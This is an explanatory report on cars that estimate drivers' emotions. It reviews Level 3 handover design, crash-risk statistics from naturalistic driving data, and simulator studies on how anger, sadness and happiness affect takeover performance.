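# Cars that detect a driver's emotions: calming prompts and the timing of handovers from automated driving

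## What is an emotion-aware car, and what happens when it hands back control?

An emotion-aware car uses sensors and software to estimate what its driver feels, and responds to that estimate. The response may be small, such as softer lighting or a spoken suggestion to breathe slowly. If the car can drive itself for part of a journey, the estimate could also affect when it hands control back to the driver.

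Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway and the driver, who is free to look away from the road, reads a message saying that a parent is in hospital. The planned exit is three minutes away, and the driver will have to take over before the slip road because the automation works only on the motorway. At 95 km/h, the top speed of a system that Mercedes-Benz sold in Germany until recently, the car covers a little under five kilometres in three minutes. It could play a calming prompt, continue past the exit and return control later, or hand over as planned. The right choice depends on whether distress makes people drive worse, whether the car can detect it, whether a prompt can relieve it in time, and how long the automation can safely continue.

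### Why the question arises at Level 3

SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, ranks driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 0, the person does all the driving. A Level 1 car can steer or control its speed, and a Level 2 car can do both at once, but the driver must watch the road throughout and stays responsible. At Level 3, called conditional automation, the car does all the driving under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must be ready to take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car can bring itself to safety, so nobody needs to be ready to take over as long as it stays within its operating conditions. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere a person can.

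At Level 2, an upset driver poses much the same problem as in an ordinary car, because the driver is supposed to be supervising all along. At Level 4, the driver's mood hardly matters to safety while the automation is running. At Level 3, drivers are free to read an upsetting message but must then take back control, sometimes within seconds. The car has some leeway over when to hand back control, at least where it can predict that the conditions it can drive in will end, as at a motorway exit.

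Carmakers' labels make the levels of automation harder to tell apart. "Level 2++" is an industry term for assistance that can follow a whole route through city traffic while the driver remains responsible. A car that allows hands-free driving is not necessarily Level 3. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) describes a motorway assistant that works hands-free at up to 130 km/h, but Mercedes says its drivers must always be ready to take over.

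### A handover, step by step

Handover means the car giving control back, and takeover means the driver resuming it. The exchange begins with a takeover request (a "transition demand" in UN vehicle rules), usually a sound together with a symbol on the display. *Examining the effects of emotional valence and arousal on takeover performance* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a driving simulator at the University of Michigan in which a voice said "takeover" while an icon showed a pair of red hands on a red steering wheel.

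The driver then has to stop what they were doing, look at the road, and put their hands back on the wheel and their feet back on the pedals. Meanwhile, they have to work out what the traffic is doing and choose a response. This may be harder than the physical part, since someone who has spent ten minutes on a phone hasn't been keeping track of the cars around them. The driver deliberately steers, brakes or accelerates for the first time only after these steps.

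Du and colleagues measured takeover time, which is commonly defined as the time from the request until the driver has turned the steering wheel by two degrees or pressed a pedal by 10 per cent of its travel, whichever happens first. This is easy to measure but shows little about how well the person drives, because a startled wrench of the wheel counts as a takeover just as a considered lane change does. They therefore also measured takeover quality, meaning how smoothly and safely the driver handles the car after the request. Their measures were the highest acceleration, the highest jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a lurch) and the shortest time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if neither changed speed or course.

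The handover is complete only when the driver is holding a steady speed and lane position, which can be well after their first input. If the driver doesn't respond to the request, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually slowing to a stop. The time budget is the interval between the request and the point where the automation can no longer cope, and it limits what the driver can do before that point.

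### Describing what the driver feels

Everyday words for emotions are hard to turn into measurements, so much driving research instead uses two dimensions that the psychologist James Russell set out in 1980. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is, and arousal is how activated or calm the person is. Anger is unpleasant and high in arousal, while sadness is unpleasant but usually low in arousal. Joy is pleasant and high in arousal, and calm is pleasant and low in arousal.

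Du and colleagues preferred this scheme to a list of separate emotions because, they argue, valence and arousal appear to influence thought and behaviour by different mechanisms. For example, arousal might speed up a driver's reactions, while valence affects how widely the driver attends to the scene. But a system that reports only these two numbers could not separate fear from anger, since both count as unpleasant and activated. A frightened driver and an angry one may well want to do opposite things with the accelerator.

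The cause of an emotion also matters. The hospital message produces an incidental emotion, one caused by something outside the driving task. Phone calls and films can do the same, and most experiments use such causes because researchers can control them. Rage at a driver who has just cut in is caused by something on the road, and it is directed at someone within reach of the car. Findings about one kind of emotion may not apply to the other. Incidental emotion is likely to become more common in Level 3 cars because their drivers have more time for calls and films.

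Emotion regulation is any attempt to change which emotion one has, how strong it is or how it shows. Reappraisal means reinterpreting the event that caused the emotion. For example, a driver whose parent is in hospital might consider that doctors are now looking after the parent. A distraction strategy moves attention to something else, such as music or a question about weekend plans. This differs from distraction in the road-safety sense, which means inattention to traffic, although a badly timed prompt could well produce both.

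### The 2020 proposal

The idea of connecting all this to the handover appears in the conclusion of the paper by Du and colleagues, in a paragraph of four sentences. They first say that their findings bear on the design of in-vehicle systems for emotion regulation, and that advances in machine learning make it possible to detect drivers' emotions accurately in real time. If a system detects a negative emotional state, they continue, strategies such as reappraisal and distraction can help the driver manage it, resulting in better takeover performance. The last sentence reads: "Also, the AV could even delay or avoid handing over control." (AV stands for automated vehicle.)

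That is the whole proposal, and the experiment did not test it. Film clips were used to put 32 students into different moods, and pleasant emotions went with smoother takeovers, though not faster ones. After each takeover, the students thought back to the clips and rated their own feelings on a picture scale; no software estimated their emotions. No one received a calming prompt, and the simulated car never delayed a handover because of a driver's mood. There was little time to do so, since each request came when the hazard was four seconds away.

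The experiment's finding is also about being in a particular mood, so it doesn't show what happens when a car changes a driver's mood. A student who has just watched a cheerful scene is in a pleasant mood, but a driver whom a voice has talked out of distress may be in a different state, perhaps calmer but tired, or still thinking about the message.

Delaying a handover is also different from avoiding one. A car can delay a handover only if its automation still works on the road ahead. To avoid one altogether, a Level 3 car must either find a route that stays within the conditions its automation is designed for or stop, and stopping on a motorway is risky.

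Put into practice, the proposal is a chain of four steps: sense, infer, choose and act.

Sensing means collecting signals from the driver, such as pulse, voice, skin conductance or camera images of the face. The signals have to be usable in a real cabin, where the light changes and the driver may be looking down at a phone. They also have to arrive before the handover, while there is still time to act on them.

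Inferring means identifying an emotion from the signals, then using it to predict how this driver will take over. A fast pulse could come from anger, excitement or strong coffee. Even a correctly identified emotion isn't enough to predict the takeover, because some upset people drive perfectly well. A car that correctly detects sadness but wrongly predicts a poor takeover will interfere unnecessarily.

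The software must choose whether to prompt the driver, delay the handover, stop the car or hand over as usual. It must compare how well the driver and the automation are each likely to drive over the next few minutes. An upset driver may still be safer than automation that is about to leave the conditions it can handle.

Acting means carrying out the choice without making matters worse. A calming prompt has to work in the time left, without distracting the driver from the road or annoying someone who is already angry. If the car delays the handover, it must still leave the driver enough time to take over properly later.

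Errors build up along such a chain. For illustration, if each of the four steps went right nine times in ten, and the errors were independent, all four would go right only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). So even very accurate face reading would not by itself make the proposal work.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Level 3 cars have become harder to buy since the proposal appeared. Mercedes led the field with Drive Pilot, which German regulators approved at the end of 2021 and which reached Nevada and California in 2023. Drivers could watch films while it was active. According to Carscoops, it eventually ran at up to 95 km/h in Germany but only 60 km/h in the United States. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reports in *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) that the system also needed fine weather, daylight and a detailed map of the road, and that it cost €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany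 or $2,500 a year in the United States.

Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the new S-Class in January 2026 and later out of the revised EQS. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* describes it as the only Level 3 product American drivers had ever had. The reasons were mostly commercial, but they included the handover. heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* explains that too few customers wanted a system that was limited to 95 km/h, had many other restrictions, and required them to be ready to take over within a few seconds.

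Early in the year, Mercedes representatives told WardsAuto that engineers were working towards a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph. But by November, 快科技 was reporting that the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, planned to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, with production cars after 2030. The later report is probably the better guide to the company's plans.

Other European makers have also pulled back. Padeanu reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) that BMW, citing weak demand, does not offer its Level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series, though development continues. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its system was ready for deployment. It then shelved the project over cost, technical difficulty and uncertain demand, and 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) notes that the product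 never reached the market.

China is slowly moving the other way. It granted its first conditional approvals for Level 3 cars in December 2025 and introduced mandatory safety standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in August 2026, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). The motoring blogger 轮胎上的印迹 (2026) reports in *我国首批 L3 级自动驾驶车型准入许可公布* that the approved cars are Changan's Deepal SL03 and BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S, which run in designated areas of Chongqing and Beijing.

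Private buyers apparently cannot buy either model. AI透视镜 (2026) reports in *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* that designated fleet operators run both, at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and 80 km/h in Beijing, and that the public can ride in them only by hailing one. These details are tentative because the source is a machine-made digest of social media posts.

More Level 3 cars are planned. Changan expects mass production in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026). Volkswagen is testing in Hefei and wants its technology ready by the same year, according to Xinhua's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026). TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports that BYD obtained a permit in December 2026 for tests at up to that speed. At 120 km/h, a car travels two kilometres for every minute it delays a handover.

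A calming prompt, unlike a delayed handover, doesn't require automated driving, and carmakers have tried milder versions for years. Mercedes has offered a feature called Energizing Coach, which can use pulse and stress readings from a compatible smartwatch to recommend a programme of lighting, music and seat massage. In Las Vegas in 2019, Kia showed a prototype cabin that adjusted its interior to emotions estimated from the face, heart rate and skin. Both systems were meant to improve comfort and did not affect the timing of handovers.

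Richer sensing is still done in laboratories. The news article *给汽车装上“情绪雷达” 中国团队打造新一代AI座舱* (杜, 李 and 贾, 2026) describes its reporters' June 2026 visit to a vehicle laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where students simulated driving in a mock cabin while instruments recorded their brain activity, skin conductance and heart rate variability. Wu Ruiyi, an assistant researcher there, said a future cabin might adjust the air conditioning, play a favourite song or order a coffee on the way to work.

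The link between emotion and handover has had much less attention. *Handover and emotion*, a doctoral project description from Monash University, states that the role of the driver's emotional state at handover "remains poorly understood". The project would examine whether angry drivers resume control too aggressively, whether anxious drivers delay or resist, and whether bored drivers take longer to grasp what is happening on the road. If they do, each group would need different help, and a calming prompt could be wrong for bored drivers.

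## Do strong emotions make ordinary driving more dangerous?

According to an often-cited estimate, drivers who are visibly angry, sad, crying or agitated have 9.8 times the crash risk of drivers who are alert, attentive and sober. The estimate comes from *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo, Hankey and colleagues, 2016), an analysis of video from cars people drove in their everyday lives. Du and colleagues cite it to argue for studying emotion at takeovers. The estimate rests on few crashes and shows little about cause. Simulator experiments are better evidence on cause, and in them anger has the clearest effect.

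### Where the 9.8 figure comes from

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit volunteers' cars with cameras, radar and other sensors, and the volunteers then drive as they normally would, with no experimenter present. The study that produced the 9.8 figure followed 3,542 drivers, each for up to two years, at six American sites, according to Dingus's slides, *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results*.

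Analysts compared video of 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage with a baseline of 19,732 short clips of driving in which nothing went wrong. They picked the baseline clips at random, taking more from people who drove more, according to Young's *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors*. NEJM Journal Watch reports that they looked at the 20 seconds before the crash to judge whether the driver was impaired. Impairment included strong emotion as well as drink, drugs and drowsiness.

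The result is an odds ratio, which is the odds that a crash clip shows emotion divided by the odds that a baseline clip does. If drivers were crying in 10 of 500 crash clips and 10 of 5,000 baseline clips, the odds ratio would be (10/490) ÷ (10/4,990), or about 10. Because crashes are rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk of crashing with the emotion divided by the risk without it.

The choice of baseline raises the ratio. Dingus states in his slides that the comparison used only alert, attentive, sober driving, which he calls "model driving", and that odds ratios "will be higher" as a result. Much everyday driving falls short of that standard, because in about half of the baseline clips the driver was also doing something else, such as using a phone. An emotional driver's extra risk would be smaller if compared with everyday driving.

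Few of the crashes can have involved emotion. In a later version of the database, which Young re-analysed, 58 of 834 crashes and 381 of 19,998 baseline clips showed impairment of any kind. Emotion accounts for only some of these cases. (For the original version, Young gives 6.4 per cent of crashes, which is also about 58, but prints the count as 154.) The later counts give a simple odds ratio of about 3.8, whereas the published ratio for all impairment is 5.2. A difference in this direction is what one would expect from Dingus's remark about the baseline.

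Small counts give a wide confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Speeding, which appeared in 2.77 per cent of baseline clips, had an odds ratio of 12.8 and a 95 per cent interval from 10.1 to 16.2. Emotion was rarer, so its interval must be wider relative to its estimate. If an estimate of 9.8 were based on 15 crashes and 40 baseline clips with emotional drivers, for example, its interval would run from roughly 5 to 18.

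### What the comparison cannot show about cause

The 9.8 figure covers only emotion that is visible on camera. A driver who has just read that a parent is in hospital, but who sits silent and dry-eyed, would be counted as calm. The figure may therefore not hold for the milder states that a car with good sensors might detect.

Danger can also cause the emotion. Suppose a driver brakes hard and swears when another car cuts in, then hits the car in front ten seconds later. The video shows an angry driver just before a crash, but the traffic caused both the anger and at least part of the risk. Analysts may also have looked harder for signs of distress in crash videos, because the footage continued past the impact.

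The baseline clips were also not matched to the crashes by the driver's age or sex, the time of day or the distance to a junction, as Young points out. If people argue more in evening traffic, and crashes are more common then anyway, emotion will look more dangerous than it is.

Young's re-analysis focused mainly on speeding and shows how much such estimates can change. The published figure of 12.8 appeared to combine two behaviours. After separating them and removing clips with other errors, impairments or side tasks, Young obtained 5.4 for exceeding the speed limit and 71.5 for driving too fast for the conditions while under the limit. Young did not recalculate the figure of 9.8 for emotion, which also combines different states, including fury and weeping. Later writers sometimes overlook this. *ViE-Take*, a paper introducing a dataset on emotion and takeovers, uses the figure to illustrate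 the danger of anger alone.

One better method is propensity score weighting, which adjusts the comparison so that the two groups are similar on measured characteristics. Danni Lu, Feng Guo and Fan Li have used it with naturalistic driving data to estimate the effect of phone use on crashes. It could also be used to estimate the effect of emotion, but the estimate would be imprecise because there are so few cases.

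### A large ratio and a small share

Suppose all the same that the ratio is right and entirely causal. The share of all crashes attributable to emotion would still depend on how often people drive in that state. If *p* is the proportion of ordinary driving in which the factor is present and *R* is the odds ratio, the share is

p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1)).

For visible impairment of every kind, NEJM Journal Watch gives *p* as 1.92 per cent and *R* as 5.2. This makes *p*(*R* − 1) about 0.081 (0.0192 × 4.2) and the share about 7.5 per cent (0.081/1.081). With the simple ratio of 3.8, the share is about 5 per cent. Emotion's share must be smaller, because these figures also include drink, drugs and drowsiness.

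How much smaller depends on how common emotion is. If two clips in every thousand show it, then at 9.8 times the risk those two would produce as many crashes as 19.6 ordinary clips, compared with the 998 ordinary clips that remain. Emotion would then be present in about 1.9 per cent of crashes and would account for about 1.7 per cent, since a few of those drivers would have crashed anyway.

Distraction raises risk much less than strong emotion does, but it is much more common. Hankey (2016) reports in *Distractions and emotions* that distracted drivers have double the risk, and Young's tables show side tasks in 51.9 per cent of baseline clips.

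| Factor | Share of ordinary driving (p) | Odds ratio (R) | Share of crashes attributable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side tasks (distraction) | 51.9% | 2 | about 34% |
| Any visible impairment | 1.92% | 5.2 | about 7.5% |
| Visible emotion | 0.2% (assumed) | 9.8 | about 1.7% |

So a car that calmed every visibly distraught driver would prevent few crashes overall, though it might greatly help a driver who was crying. This estimate leaves out hidden emotion, which could be far more common and whose risk nobody can measure from these videos.

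### What simulators show, emotion by emotion

Experiments can test whether emotions affect driving by randomly assigning people different emotions or putting the same person through several, but they use small samples and simulated crashes.

Anger is the emotion most consistently linked to more dangerous driving. Du and colleagues describe a simulator study by Abdu, Shinar and Meiran (2012) in which 15 licensed drivers crossed more yellow lights when angry and tended to drive faster. *Impacts of anger on driving performance* assigned 78 people to an anger, physical distraction, mental distraction or control condition. Anger impaired driving at least as much as the distractions did, specifically when a light turned yellow. The cause of the anger may not matter much. In *Introducing a multivariate model for predicting driving performance*, drivers angered by film clips and drivers angered by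 simulated traffic both drove faster and accelerated harder. However, highly motivated male drivers also drove this way whatever they felt, so calming them would presumably have changed little.

Angry drivers also seem to notice less without realising it. In *Anger Effects on Driver Situation Awareness and Driving Performance* (2014), Jeon, Walker and Gable put 30 students in either an angry or a neutral mood, then had them drive a route with ten hazards, each recognisable three to five seconds ahead. The angry students drove worse and were less aware of their surroundings, yet they rated their own driving and workload much as the others did. In *Am I Really Angry?* (2023), a simulator study of 30 people at three intensities of anger, the mildly angry participants sped and failed to recognise that they were angry. Asking drivers whether they are angry would miss such people.

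Findings on sadness are less consistent. The review *Affective Automotive User Interfaces* (2020) cites experiments in which sad drivers took more risks and were worse at locating things on the road. But *The Effects of the Driver's Mental State and Passenger Compartment Conditions* compared 17 drivers who rated themselves sad with 33 who did not, and found no significant difference in how they accelerated or braked. The sad drivers had more accidents on average, but the experimenters had not induced their sadness, so other differences between the groups could explain this.

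Happiness can also make driving worse. *Emotional driving* (2026), a study of traffic after sports matches, summarises earlier work in which anger and happiness both worsened driving overall, but only anger made it more aggressive. In another experiment it cites, both happy and angry drivers left less space to the car ahead and braked more slowly. In *Modelling the Effects of Emotional States on Driving Speed and Crashes*, 95 drivers viewed pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures before simulated pedestrian crossings and turns across traffic. Speed and crashes, however, differed between the pleasant and unpleasant conditions, which fits the view that unpleasant emotion leads to riskier driving.

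Emotional arousal can improve drivers' responses to the car in front. Trick, Brandigampola and Enns (2012), whose work Du and colleagues review, showed drivers pictures and then made the car in front brake suddenly. Drivers reacted faster after arousing pictures, whether pleasant or unpleasant, but only if the hazard followed soon after the picture. In two other experiments, drivers following another car responded better to its changes of speed with arousing music than with relaxing music. A prompt that calms an angry driver might therefore make the driver slightly less alert, at least to hazards in the next few seconds.

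### Why the experiments disagree

Studies disagree most sharply about how pleasant emotion affects lane keeping. Hancock and colleagues (2012) showed people pictures while they drove, and those who saw pleasant pictures kept their lane better than those who saw unpleasant ones. Pêcher, Lemercier and Cellier (2009) played music instead, and drivers kept their lane less well with happy music than with sad music. Du and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to how the studies induced emotion, the drivers' moods beforehand and their experience.

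The method used to induce an emotion may affect driving separately from the emotion itself. A picture takes the driver's eyes off the road, and an upsetting one may hold them for longer. Chan and Singhal (2013) found that drivers remembered more negative than positive words from roadside billboards, which suggests that the negative words drew more attention. Music leaves the eyes free, but it plays for the whole drive, and its tempo and volume may also affect driving. Happy music also tends to be livelier than sad music, so comparing the two changes arousal as well as valence.

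The two experiments did have consistent results for speed. Drivers went more slowly with pleasant pictures than with unpleasant ones, and more slowly with happy music than with sad music. Whether happy music made driving worse depends on how one weighs a less steady lane position against a lower speed.

In *Detecting sources of anger in automated driving*, participants recalled events that had made them angry, a common laboratory technique. This also brought up sadness and frustration. After a neutral driving scenario, the anger had faded but the arousal remained. If a similar experiment introduced a hazard late, it would test people who were still aroused but no longer angry, and the results would be recorded as effects of anger.

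### Evidence from real traffic

Evidence from real roads partly supports the simulator findings. Kadoya, Watanapongvanich and Khan (2021), as summarised in *Emotional driving*, found that Japanese taxi drivers drove faster when angry or sad, but not when happy or relaxed. In its link with speed, sadness seems closer to anger here than its low arousal would suggest.

Surveys suggest that anger could cause crashes by making people drive badly. *Driving Anger, Aberrant Driving Behaviors, and Road Crash Risk*, a study in China, found that misbehaviour at the wheel entirely accounted for the link between a person's tendency to get angry in traffic and their crash risk. A 2025 study of Iranian truck drivers, *Prevalence and factors associated with road traffic crashes among truck drivers*, found 4 per cent higher odds of a crash for each extra point on a scale of angry driving style. In its fuller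 model, though, careful driving was the style that mattered most. Both studies concern how prone people are to anger, rather than how angry they are on a given trip.

*Emotional driving* comes closer to a large-scale test of passing emotion. It tracks traffic speeds around five Florida stadiums from 2015 to 2019, reasoning that a narrow defeat upsets thousands of people who then drive home. Based on betting odds, 58 of the 84 American football games were expected to be close, and the home team lost 34 of those. Within 3 km of the stadium, where speeds averaged only about 22 to 26 mph, traffic moved up to 3 mph (5 km/h) faster after these defeats than after wins in games also expected to be close. The researchers found no such effect after 308 basketball games.

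The football effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled wins and losses at random 150 times, so it is probably not due to chance. Anger is still only one explanation. Disappointed fans may leave earlier while winning fans linger, which would thin out the traffic and raise the average speed without anyone driving aggressively. The researchers acknowledge that average speeds cannot separate aggressive driving from a change in the mix of vehicles. Under a stricter statistical test, the effect was concentrated 70 to 110 minutes after the final whistle. That is late for a burst of anger, although 60,000 people do take a while to leave a car park.

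The crash records include only 40 crashes in the hour after the football games, all games combined, which is too few to settle the question. An earlier study of American football and basketball by Wood, McInnes and Norton (2011) found more traffic deaths after close games, but near the winning team's home.

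## Do emotions change how well a driver takes over from automation?

In simulator experiments, angry or stressed drivers tend to handle the car worse after a takeover request. They drive faster, swerve harder or wander more in the lane, but they are not consistently slower to respond. Drivers in a pleasant mood sometimes drive more smoothly, but results are mixed on whether they also stay further from a collision.

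Du and colleagues argue that findings about ordinary driving do not settle whether emotions change how well a driver takes over from automation. A person who is already driving has to divide their attention between the road and whatever is upsetting them. A Level 3 driver can give a film their whole attention until an alarm signals them to take over, and the alarm may produce a quick response whatever their mood.

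### How researchers measure takeover quality

Maximum acceleration measures how hard the driver braked, sped up or swerved. Du and colleagues combined the forward and sideways accelerations at each instant as √(forward² + sideways²). They then took the largest value between the takeover request and when the car's centre crossed into the next lane. For example, braking at 5 m/s² while swerving at 4 m/s² gives 6.4 m/s².

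On a dry road, tyres can supply roughly 8 to 10 m/s² of acceleration, braking and steering combined, so a driver at 6.4 m/s² has little grip left, and on a wet road might already be sliding. But a hard manoeuvre can also be the right response to a late warning.

Jerk is mainly a measure of comfort. If a driver goes from no braking to braking at 5 m/s² in half a second, the jerk is 10 m/s³. Reaching the same braking in a tenth of a second gives 50 m/s³, which would throw passengers against their seat belts. Researchers also treat high jerk as a sign of aggressive driving.

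Minimum time to collision is the measure most directly related to safety. It is the shortest time to collision reached during the manoeuvre, given the car's distance from an obstacle and how fast it is closing. For example, a car 20 metres away and closing at 10 metres per second has two seconds left. A low score means the driver came close to hitting something. The measure doesn't distinguish a driver who passed close by in full control from one who barely escaped, and it isn't useful when the car crashes.

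Lane deviation is usually the standard deviation of the car's sideways position, which shows how much the car wanders. Wandering is dangerous when traffic is alongside or the road has a hard edge. The measure is harder to interpret when the driver is deliberately changing lanes.

Observers can also rate the takeover as a whole. *ViE-Take* used a five-level scale from an international technical report, ranging from loss of control, such as a collision, through near misses, driving errors and slight imprecision to perfect performance. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) separately assessed the reaction time, subjective quality and objective quality of takeovers in nine scenarios that combined three traffic densities with three side tasks.

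Experimenters choose different measures from this list, which Du and colleagues say makes earlier findings hard to summarise. It also means the same behaviour can count as good in one experiment and bad in another.

### Pleasant moods and smoother takeovers

The 2020 experiment by Du and colleagues is the main source for the claim that pleasant emotion helps drivers take over. Its 32 students, aged 21 on average, sat at a desktop simulator with a 32-inch monitor and a gaming steering wheel. Each student watched two four-minute clips for each of four moods on a tablet beside the seat, and the researchers varied the order of the moods between students.

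The sad clips were death scenes from *The Champ* and *Finding Neverland*. For anger, the students watched shootings in *Schindler's List* and *Cry Freedom*, and for happiness they watched scenes from *Bruce Almighty* and *Big Fish*. The two calm clips were a screensaver of city views and footage of trees and flowers.

Near the end of each pair, the car asked the student to take over when it was four seconds, or about 63 metres at the 35 mph limit, from roadworks, a cyclist, a police car on the shoulder or a swerving vehicle. The right response was always to move into the left lane. After each takeover, the students rated their valence and arousal during the clips on a scale from 1 to 9.

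The researchers left out one student who had not followed instructions and any takeover rated at the midpoint of either scale. The table shows the means and standard errors for the rest.

| Mood | Takeover time (s) | Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | Maximum jerk (m/s³) | Minimum time to collision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant, low arousal | 1.88 ± 0.09 | 6.56 ± 0.75 | 113 ± 18 | 0.98 ± 0.15 |
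| Unpleasant, high arousal | 1.69 ± 0.07 | 6.14 ± 0.81 | 115 ± 21 | 0.77 ± 0.15 |
| Pleasant, low arousal | 1.79 ± 0.07 | 5.85 ± 0.62 | 94 ± 17 | 0.72 ± 0.12 |
| Pleasant, high arousal | 1.88 ± 0.16 | 3.95 ± 0.79 | 42 ± 16 | 0.67 ± 0.15 |

Averaged over the two arousal levels, drivers in pleasant moods had about 23 per cent lower maximum acceleration (p = .04) and about 40 per cent lower maximum jerk (p = .01). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if mood had no effect. Neither valence nor arousal had a significant effect on takeover time or minimum time to collision.

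Du and colleagues had predicted that pleasant emotions would make takeovers smoother. They based this on the "broaden-and-build" theory in psychology, which holds that pleasant emotions widen attention and bring more possible actions to mind, while unpleasant ones narrow both. A driver with wider attention should understand the traffic sooner and find a better response than stamping on the brake. The experiment did not track the students' eyes, so it could not test whether their attention was wider.

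Students in pleasant moods took over more smoothly, but their average time to collision was shorter than in unpleasant moods, so smoother takeovers may not be safer. The difference could easily be due to chance. Du and colleagues suggest that drivers in a bad mood braked abruptly, which made the ride rougher but kept the car further from the obstacle.

Minimum time to collision is meant to measure danger, but it also leaves out the most dangerous takeovers. Five of the study's approximately 125 takeovers ended in crashes, and the researchers treated the measure as "not applicable" in those cases. The paper does not break the crashes down by mood, and five would be too few to compare anyway.

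The two significant results are also weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers ran twelve tests, for valence, arousal and their interaction on each of four measures. If mood had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be 46 per cent (1 − 0.95¹²). The two results also give little independent support to each other, because jerk is calculated from acceleration.

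A calming prompt would aim to move a driver from an unpleasant, activated state to a pleasant, quiet one. Between those two rows of the table, maximum acceleration falls only from 6.14 to 5.85 m/s², less than either standard error. Jerk falls from 115 to 94 m/s³, about one standard error. Most of the benefit appeared when students felt both pleasant and excited. The interaction between valence and arousal was not significant, so that pattern may be due to chance, but the data give little evidence that calming itself helps.

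### Happy drivers in other experiments

An earlier study by the same group found that a different mood, calm, produced the best takeovers. In *Examining the impacts of drivers' emotions on takeover readiness and performance* (Du, Ayoub and colleagues, 2019), 24 people in a desktop simulator watched films meant to induce the same four moods. Calm led to the smallest maximum forward acceleration and jerk and the largest minimum time to collision. Anger produced the lowest readiness and the most aggressive driving.

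The methods are so similar that the 24 participants in the 2019 study may be an early part of the 2020 sample, although neither paper says so. The 2019 abstract gives results by film condition, whereas the 2020 analysis used the students' own ratings. The 2019 study also measured only forward acceleration and jerk, while the 2020 study added the sideways components. If choices like these can change whether calm or excited happiness gives the best results, a designer cannot safely pick either as the target for a car's prompts.

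The clearest evidence that happiness doesn't help comes from Zieger, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*. They divided 48 students equally between happy, angry and neutral conditions. The happy and angry groups spent 12 minutes writing about a time they had felt that way, while the neutral group wrote out the previous day's schedule. Each student then took two simulated drives with a small talking robot, which was always accurate on one drive and got a third of its information wrong on the other.

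Happy, angry and neutral students did not differ significantly in takeover time, maximum jerk, speed, acceleration or steering. Takeover time averaged 3.55 seconds for happy students, 3.63 for angry ones and 3.39 for neutral ones (p = .92). Maximum jerk was 91 m/s³ in the happy group, 81 in the angry group and 86 in the neutral group.

The only significant driving result was an interaction in which happy students had higher average jerk with the unreliable robot than with the reliable one. Average jerk is a poor measure of smoothness because increases and decreases in acceleration have opposite signs and largely cancel out. The averages were all below 0.1 m/s³, while the peaks were around 80 or 90.

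Happy students also knew less about what was going on around them. The researchers paused each drive twice and asked what the students could see, what it meant and what would happen next. Happy students scored 52 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for angry students and 71 per cent for neutral ones. This is the opposite of what the broaden-and-build theory would predict.

The happiness exercise barely worked, so these results are not a decisive refutation. The happy group's happiness rose from 3.93 to only 4.40 on a seven-point scale, which was not a significant change, and the neutral group was at 3.93 when it began driving. The gap in awareness may reflect differences between the people in each group rather than their emotions. Anger rose from 1.06 to 3.13 but was back to 1.44 by the end, so some of the "angry" takeovers probably came from people who had calmed down.

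The requests were also milder than in the Michigan experiment. Some warned of an obstacle a quarter of a mile away, and the students could decline to take over. That may be why they took about twice as long to respond. Their response times varied so much (the standard deviation was about 1.8 seconds) that the experiment could easily have missed a half-second difference between moods.

### Angry drivers

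Anger has a clearer effect on how people drive after the takeover request. In an experiment at Virginia Tech, 36 people played an online game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself along a three-lane highway. The simulator had a moving base, so drivers could feel some of the car's motion. The results appear in a thesis, *Exploring the Influence of Anger on Takeover Performance in Semi-automated Vehicles* (2020), and a later article, *Exploring the Influence of Driver Affective State and Auditory Display Urgency* (2023).

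The researchers compared angry drivers with neutral ones and varied how urgent the alarm sounded. Alarms with a higher frequency and more repetitions produced faster responses. Angry and neutral drivers responded equally fast, and their glances did not differ. But the angry drivers then drove faster, took longer to change lanes and turned the steering wheel less. In the thesis, the researchers interpret this as riskier driving because neutral drivers had started their lane change earlier.

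Higher speed could explain part of the smaller wheel angle. A given turn of the wheel pushes a fast car sideways much harder than a slow one, so a faster driver needs less steering for the same lane change. The higher speed is therefore better evidence of risk than the smaller wheel angle.

This experiment suggests that a car could use a more urgent alarm to speed up the driver's response, but that the alarm would not make an angry driver slow down afterwards. It might also irritate the driver further, which the reported measures do not cover.

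Emotions can affect how professional drivers take over, too. In *Exploring driving anger-caused impairment of takeover performance among professional taxi drivers* (2024), researchers at Chang'an University put 47 taxi drivers in a simulator, some angry and some calm. Each driver faced three kinds of transition: one that the automation requested, one where the driver had to notice the need and take over unprompted, and one that was optional.

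Angry drivers took longer to take over when they needed to, and then wandered more in the lane, whether or not the car had issued a takeover request. They scanned a narrower horizontal range, were slower to look at hazards, and showed a smaller skin conductance response to them. The researchers conclude that anger narrowed attention and weakened hazard perception, which slowed the takeover. This experiment comes closer than the others to showing how an emotion could do harm, because it links anger to both where drivers looked and how they handled the car.

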